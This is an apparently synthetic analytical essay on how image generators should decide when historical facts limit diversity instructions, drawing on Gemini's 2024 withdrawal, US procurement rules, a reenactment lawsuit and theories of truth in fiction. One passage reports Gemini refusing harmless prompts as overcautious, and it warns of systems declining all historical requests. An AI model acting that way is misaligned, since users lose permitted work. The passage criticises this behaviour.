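# Graded historical-context signals for image prompts that mix history and invention

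## Diversity instructions, historical facts and the on/off gate

A text-to-image model produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Companies that offer these models to the public often add a diversity intervention, which is any instruction or technique that makes the model vary the race, gender or other traits of the people it shows. This works well for a request for "a doctor", but it makes a picture of the signers of a particular treaty inaccurate. Products that use a diversity intervention therefore need a historical-context gate, a component that determines from the prompt whether, or how far, historical facts limit the intervention.

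The simplest gate is an on/off switch. A graded gate gives more detail, such as the probability that the user wants historical accuracy, or a list of which traits in the scene are fixed by historical fact and which are open. The choice between the two matters most for mixed prompts, which combine a real period, people or event with invention, anachronism or present-day imitation.

### From prompt to picture

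In many products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt into a longer one, and the image model receives only the rewritten version. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes this arrangement in ChatGPT, where the language model GPT-4 filled in details when a request was vague and sent the result to DALL·E 3, the company's image model at the time.

Newer systems separate the steps less clearly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as built into the language model, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) introduces a "thinking mode" that reasons about the request and searches the web before producing the final picture. A current system can therefore look up who sat in the Continental Congress before drawing it. It still has to determine which of those facts the user wants the picture to respect, which is most of the difficulty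 with mixed prompts.

The rewriting step is a convenient place to add a diversity intervention. OpenAI was using one in DALL·E 2 by July 2022. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". A company spokesperson told New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to such "underspecified" prompts. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that the rewritten prompt would describe a wider range of people when the user hadn't specified a group's makeup. It also tried having a second language model revise the rewritten prompt. On an internal score that is meaningful only for comparing versions, the untuned system reached 60.8, the tuned instructions alone 64.0, and the best combination 77.1. OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone, giving up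 some performance for speed and a better user experience.

The same system card reports that rewriting can change what a prompt means. Early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human features to things that were not human. Traits could also carry over from one person to another. When a prompt placed an Asian guitarist beside a violinist of no stated race, the violinist tended to come out Asian too, though the word "African" did not have this effect.

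Developers accept these drawbacks because models without diversity instructions show a narrow range of people. In the early trial of DALL·E 3, the people were mostly white, young and female. Newer models also produce skewed results. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) examined 3,200 pictures generated from four bare prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Face-analysis software classified more than 96% of the people as white. Such software measures race only roughly, but its errors could hardly explain a skew of that size. About 94% of the people in the Google model's pictures were women, while about 71% of those in the OpenAI model's were men. Small changes of wording also had a large effect. With OpenAI's model, "a human being" produced men 99% of the time and "someone" produced women 72.5% of the time.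 *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports a similar skew in occupations. In its small comparison, which used 20 GPT-image-1 pictures per job, every construction worker was a man, as in all the older open-source models it compared.

Asking for variety does not reliably produce it. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared baseline prompts with controlled ones across five occupations. With the controlled prompts, Google's Imagen 4.0 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo produced much more diverse images, DALL·E 3 changed little, and Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform result with another. So even when the same gate lets through the same instruction, the effect can differ considerably between models.

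### The Gemini episode

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to create images of people. It withdrew the feature within three weeks, after users began posting pictures that showed the US Founding Fathers as people of color, as reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024). GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race or history* described images of Native Americans in Viking clothing and of Black, Asian and Middle Eastern people dressed as Nazi soldiers.

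Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He explained that Google had tuned the feature, which ran on an image model called Imagen 2, to avoid known problems such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. The company had also wanted the feature to work for users worldwide. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want to see a range of people.

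The tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly classed them as sensitive. Raghavan blamed these two problems for images that were "embarrassing and wrong", and Google stopped the model from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

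A historical-context gate could prevent only the misplaced variety. The refusals still matter to the design, because a developer worried by one bad picture of the past can make the system decline anything that looks historical, and a user who wanted Vikings then gets nothing. That would fall short of Raghavan's standard that people who ask for a specific type of person, or for people in a particular cultural or historical context, should get what they asked for.

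The post did not explain how the tuning worked, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini had a gate that failed or no gate. OpenAI's published rule for DALL·E 2, which depended on whether the prompt specified race or gender, shows how a gate can fail. The phrase "the Founding Fathers" contains no word for race, so a test based only on the wording will treat their race as unspecified, even though the historical record settles it. Models from other companies had the same problem. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured a loss of accuracy on real historical events when they gave diversity instructions to DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion.

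### A switch and its two errors

An on/off gate either applies the intervention or does not. Which is right depends on whether the attributes in the scene are fixed or open. A fixed attribute is a trait of the scene or its people that the prompt or the historical record settles. An open attribute is one that neither settles, so the system may vary it. Over-diversification means varying a fixed attribute, as with the altered Founding Fathers. Under-diversification means showing a narrow range of people where the attribute was open.

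An on/off gate works well for some prompts. "The signing of the Declaration of Independence" names one event with a known list of participants, all of them white men, so the gate should suspend the intervention, and nothing of value is lost. "A person walking a dog" involves no historical facts and leaves race, gender and age open, so the gate should let the intervention run. A developer whose users sent only prompts like these would need a good classifier but no new kind of output.

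The "do not apply" setting is not neutral, because it leaves every attribute that neither the prompt nor history fixes to the model's defaults, which Balestri's figures show can be lopsided. This does no harm when the prompt asks for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, since the signers' race and gender are historical facts, but it does when a prompt merely contains a historical word.

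The four prompts below, which mix history and invention, illustrate the problem. Wan and colleagues tested real events and Balestri tested generic people, but neither tested mixed prompts, so the verdicts here are based on reasoning rather than test results.

The prompt "a Viking astronaut" describes no one who ever lived, and it could mean a tenth-century Norse seafarer in a spacesuit or a modern astronaut with a Viking theme. If the gate suspends the diversity intervention, every picture will probably show the model's stock Viking, a pale bearded man, although "astronaut" describes a profession open to anyone. If the gate applies the intervention, the word "Viking" no longer influences who is depicted, and a user who wanted the Norse seafarer gets a picture of someone else.

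The prompt "a city in a world where Norse settlement in North America lasted" starts from a fact, the short-lived Norse presence in Newfoundland about a thousand years ago, and then departs from it. Without the diversity instruction, the model is likely to draw mostly Scandinavians and leave out the Indigenous peoples who already lived on the continent, along with anyone who might have arrived since. With the instruction, it is likely to draw the population of a present-day American city, which resulted from the slave trade and migrations that may never have happened in the invented history.

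For the prompt "guests at a Viking costume party", applying the diversity intervention works better than suspending it. The guests are people of today and anyone can put on a horned helmet, so suspending the intervention because of the word "Viking" is under-diversification. Applying it is close to right, but the on/off gate doesn't record what must stay fixed. A rewriting step told only to diversify "Vikings" may vary the costumes along with the guests, or drop the party and describe actual Vikings.

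The prompt "Reenactors at a Viking festival" also describes living people, so a gate that suspends the intervention wrongly treats them as the Norse they portray. But many reenactors care about historical accuracy, and a user may want the picture to look like the past they are recreating. If the gate applies the intervention, the crowd may be too varied to look like that past, though it would still suit a user who wanted a snapshot of the festival itself.

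The four failures have different causes. With the astronaut, and to some extent the reenactors, it may simply be unclear what the user wants. A confidence, the probability the gate assigns to the claim that the user wants historical accuracy, can at least record that doubt. The costume party prompt leaves little doubt about its meaning, but neither setting of the gate is fully correct, because the clothes follow a historical theme and the people wearing them do not. That case needs a partial specification, a record for each person and attribute of what is fixed, what is open and why. The alternate city needs some of both, since even a reader who understands the premise perfectly has to decide how much real history survives it. An on/off gate still has the advantage of being easy to build and test, which matters a good deal if mixed prompts turn out to be rare.

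### Executive Order 14319

On July 23, 2025, US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on government purchases of AI. In its opening section, Trump (2025) complained that "one major AI model" had altered the race or sex of Vikings, the Pope and the Founding Fathers in pictures that users requested. The order does not name the model, but attributes the changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy.

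The order's "truth-seeking" principle requires language models to be truthful when users seek factual information or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A companion principle forbids manipulating responses in favor of "ideological dogmas". These rules bind federal agencies as buyers and do not regulate what companies offer the public. Although the order's complaint is about images, the rules cover large language models, which the order defines as systems that generate natural-language responses.

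Later guidance narrowed that gap only slightly. Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the implementing memo from the White House budget office, applies the principles to any language model an agency procures, except in national security systems. For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" to inform the documentation they request, though they may go further. The memo treats multimodal tools the same way, so it is unclear how an agency should handle a language model that also generates images, such as GPT-4o. An agency that wants extra assurance about a language model may ask for its standing instructions, particularly those on handling information that is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. This provision could apply directly to a historical-context gate, because in a product with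 a rewriting step, the diversity intervention may be part of those instructions. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Contract language has since stopped specifying historical accuracy. A June 2026 draft clause from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, still required contractors to prioritize it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The version that took effect on October 19, quoted by Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, calls for "reasonable efforts" to prioritize "accuracy" and keeps the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. The executive order still binds the agencies, as Will (2026) pointed out in *'Hallelujah'*. The Pentagon reinforced the order the next day with a memo, described by Harper (2026)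 in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, that calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract terms.

None of these documents gives a test for prompts that mix history and invention. A request for a Viking astronaut hardly seeks factual information, while a request for reenactors might. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty fits a graded gate better than an on/off switch, which has no setting for uncertain cases. But that duty was meant for written answers, where a model can add a qualifying sentence, and a single picture has no obvious place for one.

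## The person shown and the part played in costumes, reenactments and casting

A request for Viking reenactors is hard to classify because every figure in the scene is both a person shown and a part played. The person shown is the one whose face and body appear in the picture, such as an accountant from Leeds. The part is the person or type the accountant is pretending to be. In a plain request for "a Viking", the two are the same, so whatever historians know about Vikings applies directly to the figure. At a costume party or a reenactment, they differ. What historians know then applies to the tunic and the shield, but it applies to the wearer only if somebody wants the wearer to resemble the part.

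Philosophers have debated these two layers in photography. Boardman (2021) gives the example of news footage in the film *Gone Girl* that shows both the character Nick Dunne and the actor Ben Affleck. Scruton, in *Photography and Representation*, held that the camera contributes nothing to the fiction, because a film is a photograph of a dramatic performance. On that view, someone who photographs a model and calls her Venus has a picture of a representation of Venus. Alward, in *Varieties of Photographic Fictions*, replies that photographers can make fictions themselves, much as a director does by casting an actor. Both assume that somebody stood in front of the camera. A text-to-image model has no such person to record, so for "an actor playing a Viking" it must generate the actor as well as the part. A diversity intervention can therefore change the actor without changing the costume.

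### Wording that signals imitation

A few extra words in a prompt can move the historical constraint from the person to the clothes, or to a block of stone.

| Prompt | What the picture shows | What the Viking Age settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a Viking" | A Norse person of about the 9th to 11th century | Clothing, gear and the likely range of appearance | Age, build, hair |
| "a man dressed as a Viking" | A man in costume, probably today | The theme of the costume | Race, age, build |
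| "a statue of a Viking" | Carved stone or cast metal | The sculptor's subject | Material, style, date of the statue |
| "an actor playing a Viking" | A performer, probably today | The part, and usually the costume | Who got the part |

Even the clothes follow the period only loosely. Archaeologists have found no sign that Viking warriors wore horned helmets, but plastic horns are right for a costume party, and a nineteenth-century statue of a Viking may have horns too. A gate that "corrected" the helmet would make both pictures wrong.

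Linguists have long disagreed about expressions of this sort. Most adjectives narrow a noun, so a carnivorous mammal is both carnivorous and a mammal. The traditional account puts "fake" and "counterfeit" in a separate class, called privative, because nothing is both a counterfeit N and an N. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, objects that people readily ask "Is that gun real or fake?", which would be an odd question if "gun" already excluded fakes. She proposes that listeners who hear "fake" or "real" stretch the noun to cover imitations, and "fake" then picks out the imitations. She explains "stone lion" and "rubber duck" by the same stretching. Guerrini (2024), in *Keeping Fake Simple*, rejects the stretching and argues that a fake N is something that is meant to resemble an N but is not one.

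Both theories have much the same implications for an image prompt. An imitation keeps the look of the original without belonging to its category, so facts about who the Vikings were no longer apply automatically to a person in a Viking helmet. Partee also points out that a parent with a picture book says "There's the doggy!" and never "There's the picture of the doggy!" People name imitations after the originals without noticing, so a gate has to allow for the fact that a user who types "Vikings marching down Main Street" may well mean the local reenactment club.

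How much of the original an imitation keeps also varies. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, give the example of a fake crowd, which might still count as a crowd if it consists of paid actors but hardly does if it consists of painted dummies. They compared language models with human judgments on 798 adjective-noun pairs. Without context, people disagreed widely about many pairs with words like "fake", but a description of about 50 words settled a smaller set of pairs. The best models they tested did about as well as people when given that description, but no model matched the spread of human answers on more than 75% of the pairs without it. Those models are now old, and a gate built on a current one should seldom misread "dressed as a Viking". A bare noun may be harder to interpret, because the people who write prompts may not agree on what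 it means.

"Dressed as" also doesn't specify the date. "A woman dressed as a Union soldier" could describe a hobbyist last summer or a woman who enlisted under a man's name in 1861. In the second case, the historical period applies to the woman as well as her uniform. A lawsuit over an American battlefield brought up examples of both.

### Cook v. Babbitt

In 1989 Lauren Cook attended a Civil War event at Antietam National Battlefield in Maryland as a Confederate fifer. Park rangers confronted her as she left the women's restroom and told her she could finish the weekend only in a dress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woman Wins Fight Over Civil War ‘Battle’ Garb*. *A Woman in Soldier’s Dress* (Smith, 2015) recounts that she refused and they told her to leave. In February 1991 Cook sued the Secretary of the Interior, who is responsible for the National Park Service.

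In the Los Angeles Times' *Woman Fights to Share Civil War* (1991), the park's superintendent, Richard Rambur, defended the policy by saying that anything portrayed at Antietam had to give an accurate picture of the battle of September 17, 1862. He applied this standard to the reenactor's body as well as the uniform. The park also restricted children from playing soldiers, although some may have fought there, because their presence "does not portray the norm". Women could roll bandages, search the field for a loved one or play the nurse Clara Barton.

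The government's lawyers made a narrower case. According to *Cook v. Babbitt* (Lamberth, 1993), they argued that officials had objected to Cook's costume as inaccurate, partly because she had failed to disguise her sex, and that anyone who met the same standard could play any role. They did not try to justify using sex as a stand-in for authenticity, so the remaining question was whether officials had done so. Lamberth, the district judge, found for Cook. According to the Los Angeles Times, he held that "categorically barring women from portraying male soldiers" was unconstitutional, and that officials could not exclude or even approach people because they had failed to disguise their sex.

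The ruling is weaker support for open casting than it appears. The government never argued that accuracy justified choosing soldiers by sex, so Lamberth did not have to weigh that argument, and Cook accepted that parks could ask volunteers to mask inaccurate features, including their sex. The opinion's description of the Park Service guideline, which set a different standard of accuracy for each type of presentation, is more useful for designing a gate.

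In a "costumed interpretation", a guide wears period clothes and talks about the past without pretending to be anyone. Accuracy here covers the clothes and the information. A white guide could dress as Frederick Douglass, the Black abolitionist, and a burly, bearded ranger could explain the suffragettes in a suffragette's dress, provided each pointed out the discrepancy. In "living history", performers speak as people of the past and cannot correct a false impression without breaking the illusion. Accuracy there also covers physical characteristics that remain identifiable after costume and makeup. For a "cultural demonstration" such as a tribal dance, the guideline preferred members of the group. A benchmark question about who should avoid wearing a war bonnet at a costume party reflects a similar concern.

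A generated picture of a reenactment can resemble either the guide or the living-history performer. If it shows spectators with phones along the rope, viewers can see that the soldiers are hobbyists, and a varied crowd of soldiers misleads nobody. A tight shot of a charging regiment with nothing modern in the frame is like living history, because viewers who haven't seen the prompt can't tell that it shows a reenactment. A system could therefore let the people in a reenactment vary and ask the image model to include a few visible signs of the present. This suggestion is based on analogy, and none of the image-model studies described so far tested it.

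Cook also argued that women had in fact fought at Antietam. Blanton (1993), in *Women Soldiers of the Civil War*, found women soldiers in the army's own files. Both sides forbade women to enlist, so they joined under men's names. One "John Williams" of the Seventeenth Missouri Infantry was discharged because the soldier "proved to be a woman". Blanton counted at least four women at Antietam. The National Park Service's *Women at Antietam* now describes about eight, though some cases are doubtful. Cook and Blanton later documented some 250 women soldiers for a book they wrote together, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Covert Force*.

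Rambur was still right about the norm. The 1991 Los Angeles Times article gave historians' estimate as about 400 women among 3 million soldiers, or one in 7,500. Blanton's figure of roughly 750 would make it one in 4,000, and she concedes that they were "statistically irrelevant" beside the number of men. At those rates, a woman would appear in only one of every 40 to 75 pictures of a hundred soldiers, and she would usually look like a young man because she had to pass as one to serve. The record therefore supports including women in the ranks at Antietam, but it gives little support to making them recognizable as women.

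Reenactors' standards are looser and more uneven. Smith describes a "fifteen yard rule", under which a woman playing a soldier should not be recognizable as a woman from that distance. The equivalent in a picture is the size of the figure, since a face in the back row shows much less than a portrait. Civil War enthusiasts also argued over whether middle-aged men with beer bellies had a better claim than Cook to portray an 18-year-old rebel. The same objection applies to gates. A system that holds race and gender strictly to the record but fills the regiment with 50-year-olds enforces accuracy for only some of the traits that history settles.

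### Casting and the objection from accuracy

Producers who cast historical roles have to decide how closely the performer should resemble the part. Lin-Manuel Miranda's musical *Hamilton* (2015) has mostly Black, Latino and Asian American performers playing the American Founders. This changes the person shown but not the part, and few people leave the theater with a new belief about George Washington's ancestry. Supporters say the casting lets the country's present population tell its founding story and gives performers leading roles that strict resemblance would deny them. The historian Lyra Monteiro objected that the show puts Black actors in the roles of slaveholders while leaving out the Black people who lived around them. Her objection is about which parts the show includes, so choosing different performers would not resolve it.

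The television series *Bridgerton* (2020), set in Regency London, is often mentioned alongside *Hamilton*, but its writers changed the part of Queen Charlotte itself. She is Black within the story, and the plot credits her marriage to the king with opening the aristocracy to Black families. This makes the series closer to alternate history, and it shares that genre's problem of deciding which real facts still hold under the premise.

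The dispute over Netflix's *Queen Cleopatra* (2023) was fiercer. The series cast Adele James, a British actress of mixed heritage, as the last queen of Egypt's Macedonian Greek dynasty. Egyptian antiquities officials called this a falsification of history. Mostafa Waziri, who then headed the country's Supreme Council of Antiquities, argued that its makers had to get the facts right because the series was a documentary and not a drama. The director, Tina Gharavi, answered that Cleopatra more likely resembled James than Elizabeth Taylor, who played her in 1963. Historians do not know who Cleopatra's mother was, so her ancestry is partly uncertain. But Gharavi was making a claim about Cleopatra's appearance, as was a speaker in the trailer who remembered her grandmother insisting that Cleopatra was Black. After such claims, the makers could no longer use the defense available to *Hamilton*,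 that casting an actor of a given race implies nothing about the character's race.

Much of the disagreement is about whether viewers will take the performer's looks as information about the person portrayed. They are less likely to do so when there is a stage and a playbill, and more likely when they are watching a documentary with a narrator and interviews with scholars. The Park Service made nearly the same distinction between a guide who can explain himself and a performer who cannot.

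A gate could apply the distinction between performer and part to prompts fairly directly. "The Founding Fathers in a school play" describes schoolchildren, who can be of any race or gender but should still wear period wigs. "A still from a documentary about Cleopatra" also implies a performance, but many viewers expect resemblance in a documentary, so the case for keeping the actress close to the historical record is much stronger. "Cleopatra" alone names a part and no performer, so the safest reading is the historical queen.

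### Roman soldiers outside the Colosseum

Some prompts don't indicate whether the scene is the past or an imitation of it. The obvious reading of "Roman soldiers outside the Colosseum" is ancient legionaries in front of a building that opened in AD 80, but the phrase also describes the costumed "centurions" tourists see there today. In October 2017 police fined two of them €400 each outside the monument and confiscated their costumes (ANSA, 2017). Wanted in Rome's *Rome police swoop on Colosseum centurions* describes six more, whom police caught pestering visitors for souvenir photographs near the metro station. The phrase could also mean modern soldiers. According to Newsit's *Ρώμη*, which relays a CNN report from 2026, armed Italian soldiers in camouflage guard the city's busiest sights.

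Only the costumed centurions are playing someone other than themselves. Their armor should look roughly Roman, but they can be of any race or age. The legionaries should be men, though their origins can be fairly varied because the Roman army recruited widely. Ancient history has no bearing on the soldiers in camouflage, who are not imitating anyone.

The background has to match whichever reading the system picks. Because every photograph of the Colosseum shows a ruin, an image model may well put legionaries in front of broken walls and so accidentally depict modern impersonators. Adding "in AD 80" to the prompt would call for an intact building and faces that fit the period, while adding "posing with tourists" would call for the ruin and allow anyone to be wearing the helmets. If the user adds neither, the system has to guess.

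## Which real facts carry over into fantasy and alternate history

Given a prompt for "a Viking riding a dragon over a burning monastery", the system has to decide how much of the real Viking Age to keep. Because the scene is openly invented, the system doesn't have to guess between past and present, as it does with the soldiers at the Colosseum. The prompt doesn't mention the rider's clothes or race. Any illustrator would assume that a rider who let go would fall, even though the prompt doesn't mention gravity either.

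Philosophers and literary theorists use the term "truth in fiction" for the problem of what holds in a story beyond what its text states. They wrote their rules for readers of novels, so the rules apply to image prompts only by analogy.

### Rules for filling in a story

*Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) defines truth in a story using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. The relevant worlds are those in which somebody tells the story as known fact. Under the paper's first rule, Analysis 1, a claim is true in the story if at least one such world where the claim holds is closer to our own than every such world where it fails. In an example from Ryan's *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* never mentions Bordeaux, but Bordeaux exists in the novel because a France without it would differ needlessly from the real one.

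Analysis 1 can bring in facts that the storyteller's community didn't know. The philosopher Kendall Walton imagined a society that believes the earth is flat and tells a story ending with a ship sailing past the horizon. Under Analysis 1, the ship sails on safely because the earth is really round, although the original audience would have assumed the crew was lost. Lewis's Analysis 2 avoids this by measuring closeness from the world as the story's community of origin believed it to be, so the ship goes over the edge.

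Walton's own rules, from *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), form a similar pair. Both start from the claims r1 to rn that the story has already established. Under the Reality Principle, a further claim q is true in the story, other things being equal, if and only if q would be true if r1 to rn were true. Under the Mutual Belief Principle, q is true in the story if and only if the artist's society mutually believes that q would be true if r1 to rn were true.

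Neither rule works for every story. A dragon in a tale about knights breathes fire unless the text indicates otherwise, even though a world without fire-breathing animals would be closer to ours. The Mutual Belief Principle has an uglier result: slavery is morally just in the worlds of many old stories whose plots don't involve it, because their first readers thought it was. Walton denied that any single rule could explain how people interpret fiction.

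Ryan (1980), in *Fiction, Non-Factuals, and the Principle of Minimal Departure*, made the idea easier to use. Under her principle, readers imagine a fictional world as close as possible to the real one, changing only what the text requires. The handbook entry *Possible Worlds* gives the example of a winged horse, which readers picture as an ordinary horse with wings. Some critics objected that this makes every fictional world realistic and proposed a principle of maximal departure for strange or fantastic works. Ryan replied that maximal departure gives the imagination nothing to work with. When Kafka turns Gregor Samsa into an insect, readers know that he has six legs, but nobody can name the thing that is maximally different from an insect.

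Other critics complained that minimal departure fills stories with irrelevant details. Ryan answered that the principle mainly rules things out. Some additions to a story are necessary, some are forbidden, and the rest are permitted. An interpretation of *Madame Bovary* can't depend on Charles Bovary having one leg, because the text would have mentioned it, but a reader may imagine Emma with blue or brown eyes. This distinction closely matches the one between fixed and open attributes. A system should respect the necessary and forbidden traits and may vary the permitted ones.

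*The real foundation of fictional worlds* (Friend, 2017) defends a broader default, the Reality Assumption, under which everything true in the real world is also true in the story unless the work excludes it. It differs from Walton's Reality Principle in how far one change spreads. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the earth is a supercomputer created by intelligent mice. If readers had to work out what the real world would be like in that case, they might have to give up everything they know about human psychology, and the hero's reactions would make no sense. Under the Reality Assumption, they drop the facts about how planets form and keep what they know about psychology.

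One awkward consequence of carrying real facts over into fiction is that the Higgs boson gives particles their mass in Voltaire's *Candide*. Friend accepts this because a story invites readers to imagine such a fact only if the question comes up, and it seldom does. Such questions come up more often in pictures. A novelist can leave a hero's skin color unstated, but an image model has to choose one to draw the hero's face.

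Experiments with readers support the idea that people start from reality when they imagine a story's world, and are more willing to give up some facts than others. In a study by Weisberg and Goodstein that Friend describes, people read three short stories, from realistic to very unrealistic, and judged whether unrelated true statements also held in each story's world. For the realistic story, they kept about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts. For the less realistic stories, they kept the mathematical facts at the same rate but only about half of the scientific ones. They were also more willing to drop facts that could easily have been different, such as which city is the capital of the United States.

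The ancestry of the people who raided monasteries is one of these looser facts. Readers who see a dragon will still expect its rider to have two arms, but some may not insist that the rider be Scandinavian. This is an extrapolation, because the study used three written stories and didn't cover anyone's appearance.

Applied strictly, minimal departure and the Reality Assumption would keep the rider Norse, because a dragon contradicts zoology but gives no reason to change who lived in tenth-century Norway. A prompt that includes a dragon therefore doesn't imply an unexpected cast, although people sometimes argue that anyone who accepts dragons has no business objecting to such a cast. But authors may depart from fact whenever they like, and a one-line prompt leaves most of the author's choices to whoever fills it in. The rules give the default reading, and a user may still ask for something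 else or a system may offer it.

### The horned helmet

Viking helmets are a good test of these rules because the popular image of them differs from the archaeological record. The best-known Viking Age helmet, from Gjermundbu in Norway, is a rounded iron cap with a guard around the eyes and no horns. Horned helmets owe much of their popularity to the costumes for the first performance of Wagner's *Ring* cycle in 1876, and cartoons and sports logos have kept them familiar.

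Suppose the dragon prompt doesn't mention a helmet but the system gives the rider one. Analysis 1, the Reality Principle, minimal departure and the Reality Assumption all imply that the helmet has no horns. Under Analysis 2 and the Mutual Belief Principle, it has horns if the user's community believes that Vikings wore them. That is hard to check, because many schoolchildren hold this belief, historians don't, and we can rarely tell from a prompt which group its writer belongs to.

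Many people also know that the horns are a myth but still expect them in a cartoon because of the genre. Ryan points out that readers build "generic landscapes" from the many works they already know, which is why a fairy tale can include a witch without explaining her. Comic Vikings belong to such a landscape, so a request for "a cartoon Viking on a dragon" supports horns, while a request for "concept art for a gritty Viking fantasy" supports the iron cap.

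Friend's reply to the flat-earth case suggests how to handle a prompt that depends on the mistaken belief. She would consult a community's beliefs only where part of the work makes no sense without them, and would depart from fact no further than that part requires. The joke in "A Viking hanging his wet socks on his helmet" depends on the helmet having horns, so the image needs them. The rest of the scene can be as accurate as it would otherwise be.

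The choice between the record and popular belief also affects the people in the picture. Many people imagine Vikings as tall, blond, bearded men, so a system that followed popular belief on helmets would have the same reason to make every Viking look like this. Image models learn from people's pictures, and the Vikings they draw by default probably owe more to this popular image than to archaeology. A gate that suspends the diversity intervention for the sake of accuracy may therefore produce an image closer to what the Mutual Belief Principle would give, including the horned helmets. To get the historical version, the system would have to add the relevant facts to the prompt.

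### A lasting Norse settlement in North America

Alternate history is harder than fantasy because the invented premise changes the causes of later events. Adding a dragon to Norway doesn't change who lived there, but a lasting Norse colony would have had descendants, trading partners and enemies.

Scholars who study what might have happened have rules for limiting speculation. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, set out six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) bases a commentary on these criteria. One of them, the minimal-rewrite rule, is to choose a starting change that alters as few well-established historical facts as possible. If a scholar changes ten things at once, nobody can tell which of them led to the different outcome.

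The rule restricts the starting change but not the consequences that follow from it. Its users also have a different goal from someone who wants a picture. Political scientist Richard Ned Lebow used minimal rewrites in his book *Forbidden Fruit* to ask what might have prevented the rise of the West. He explained on Rorotoko, a website where scholars introduce their books, that he wanted to understand the causes of the real world, not to create an alternate one. The rule gives an illustrator a date before which real history holds and a short list of changes, but not the full makeup of the population.

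One example is the prompt "a city in a world where Norse settlement in North America lasted". The smallest change that would produce such a world is probably a local one in Newfoundland soon after the year 1000. A few more ships might have come from Greenland, or the settlers might have stayed on good terms with the Indigenous people they fight in the sagas.

A picture set around 1050 would leave the system little freedom. The settlers would have come from Greenland and Iceland, with the same looks, clothes, tools and turf houses as the people they left behind. Their neighbors would be the Indigenous peoples who lived there in real history. A colony lasts only if it has families, so showing only warriors would contradict the prompt, and women and children belong in the picture even with no diversity instruction. The city hardly fits, because a colony of that age would be a cluster of farms.

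By about 1520, some twenty generations later, the premise could have changed nearly everything about the people in the picture, including their ancestry, clothes, religion and language. In real history, Spanish soldiers were conquering Mexico by then, and slave traders had begun bringing Africans to the Caribbean. Neither event has to happen in the invented world. Centuries of contact could have spread European diseases earlier, carried ironworking inland and given European kings a different idea of what lay across the Atlantic. The coastline is still fixed, and people had still lived on the continent for thousands of years before any Norse ship arrived.

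Even so, not every cast is equally plausible. People of Norse, Indigenous and mixed descent follow directly from the premise, while other groups need an explanation of how they got there. The mix also depends on which small change to history the illustrator starts from. Centuries of intermarriage are likely if peace with the neighbors saved the colony, but the town might look much more Scandinavian if it was saved by extra ships. The two changes are about equally small, so the illustrator can't use the minimal-rewrite rule to choose between them.

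The rules for fiction lead to different pictures here too. The Reality Assumption keeps every real event that the prompt doesn't exclude, so it keeps Columbus and the slave trade. A reader who follows it strictly could picture something like a present-day American city with some Norse street names. Under Walton's Reality Principle, the reader would instead ask what would have happened if the colony had survived, which would put Columbus and the slave trade in doubt. Friend notes a milder version of the problem in Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, which adds an invented village to the map of Nigeria. Many versions of the surrounding country are equally close to the real one, so the village's wider effects remain open.

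The degree of mixture, meaning how much of the scene is historical, falls between 1050 and 1520 as the effects of the premise accumulate. A system can't estimate it without knowing the date of the change and the date of the picture, and the prompt gives neither.

### Joining "Viking" to "astronaut"

The prompt "a Viking astronaut" combines two kinds of people, and readers have to decide which traits of each carry over. They have no date when history changed and no chain of events to follow.

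In a simple model that Jönsson and Hampton describe, a modifier changes one trait and leaves the noun's other traits unchanged. A blue apple has the usual shape, peel and seeds, and only its color is unusual. The model applies only when the phrase is new and the modifier is compatible with the noun. It hardly applies to "Viking astronaut", because "Viking" affects the astronaut's clothes, century and technology.

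*Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts* (Hampton, 1996) describes an experiment that the psychologist James Hampton published in 1987. He gave people pairs of overlapping categories, such as pets and birds. Some participants listed attributes of one category or the other, and some listed attributes of the combination. New groups then rated how important every attribute on the pooled list was for each category and for the combination, in both orders ("pets which are also birds" and "birds which are also pets").

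People mostly pooled the attributes of the two categories and dropped those that were not important enough on average. But they kept any attribute that was necessary for either category and excluded any that was impossible for either. Attributes that were generally but not necessarily true of one category sometimes disappeared. One category could also influence the result more than the other.

People rated a few attributes important for the combination but unimportant for both categories. There were 3 among 174 on strict scoring, which required the attribute to be important in both orders, and 11 on lenient scoring. Most came from familiar examples. People know that pet birds live in cages because they have seen them there, rather than by working it out from "pet" and "bird".

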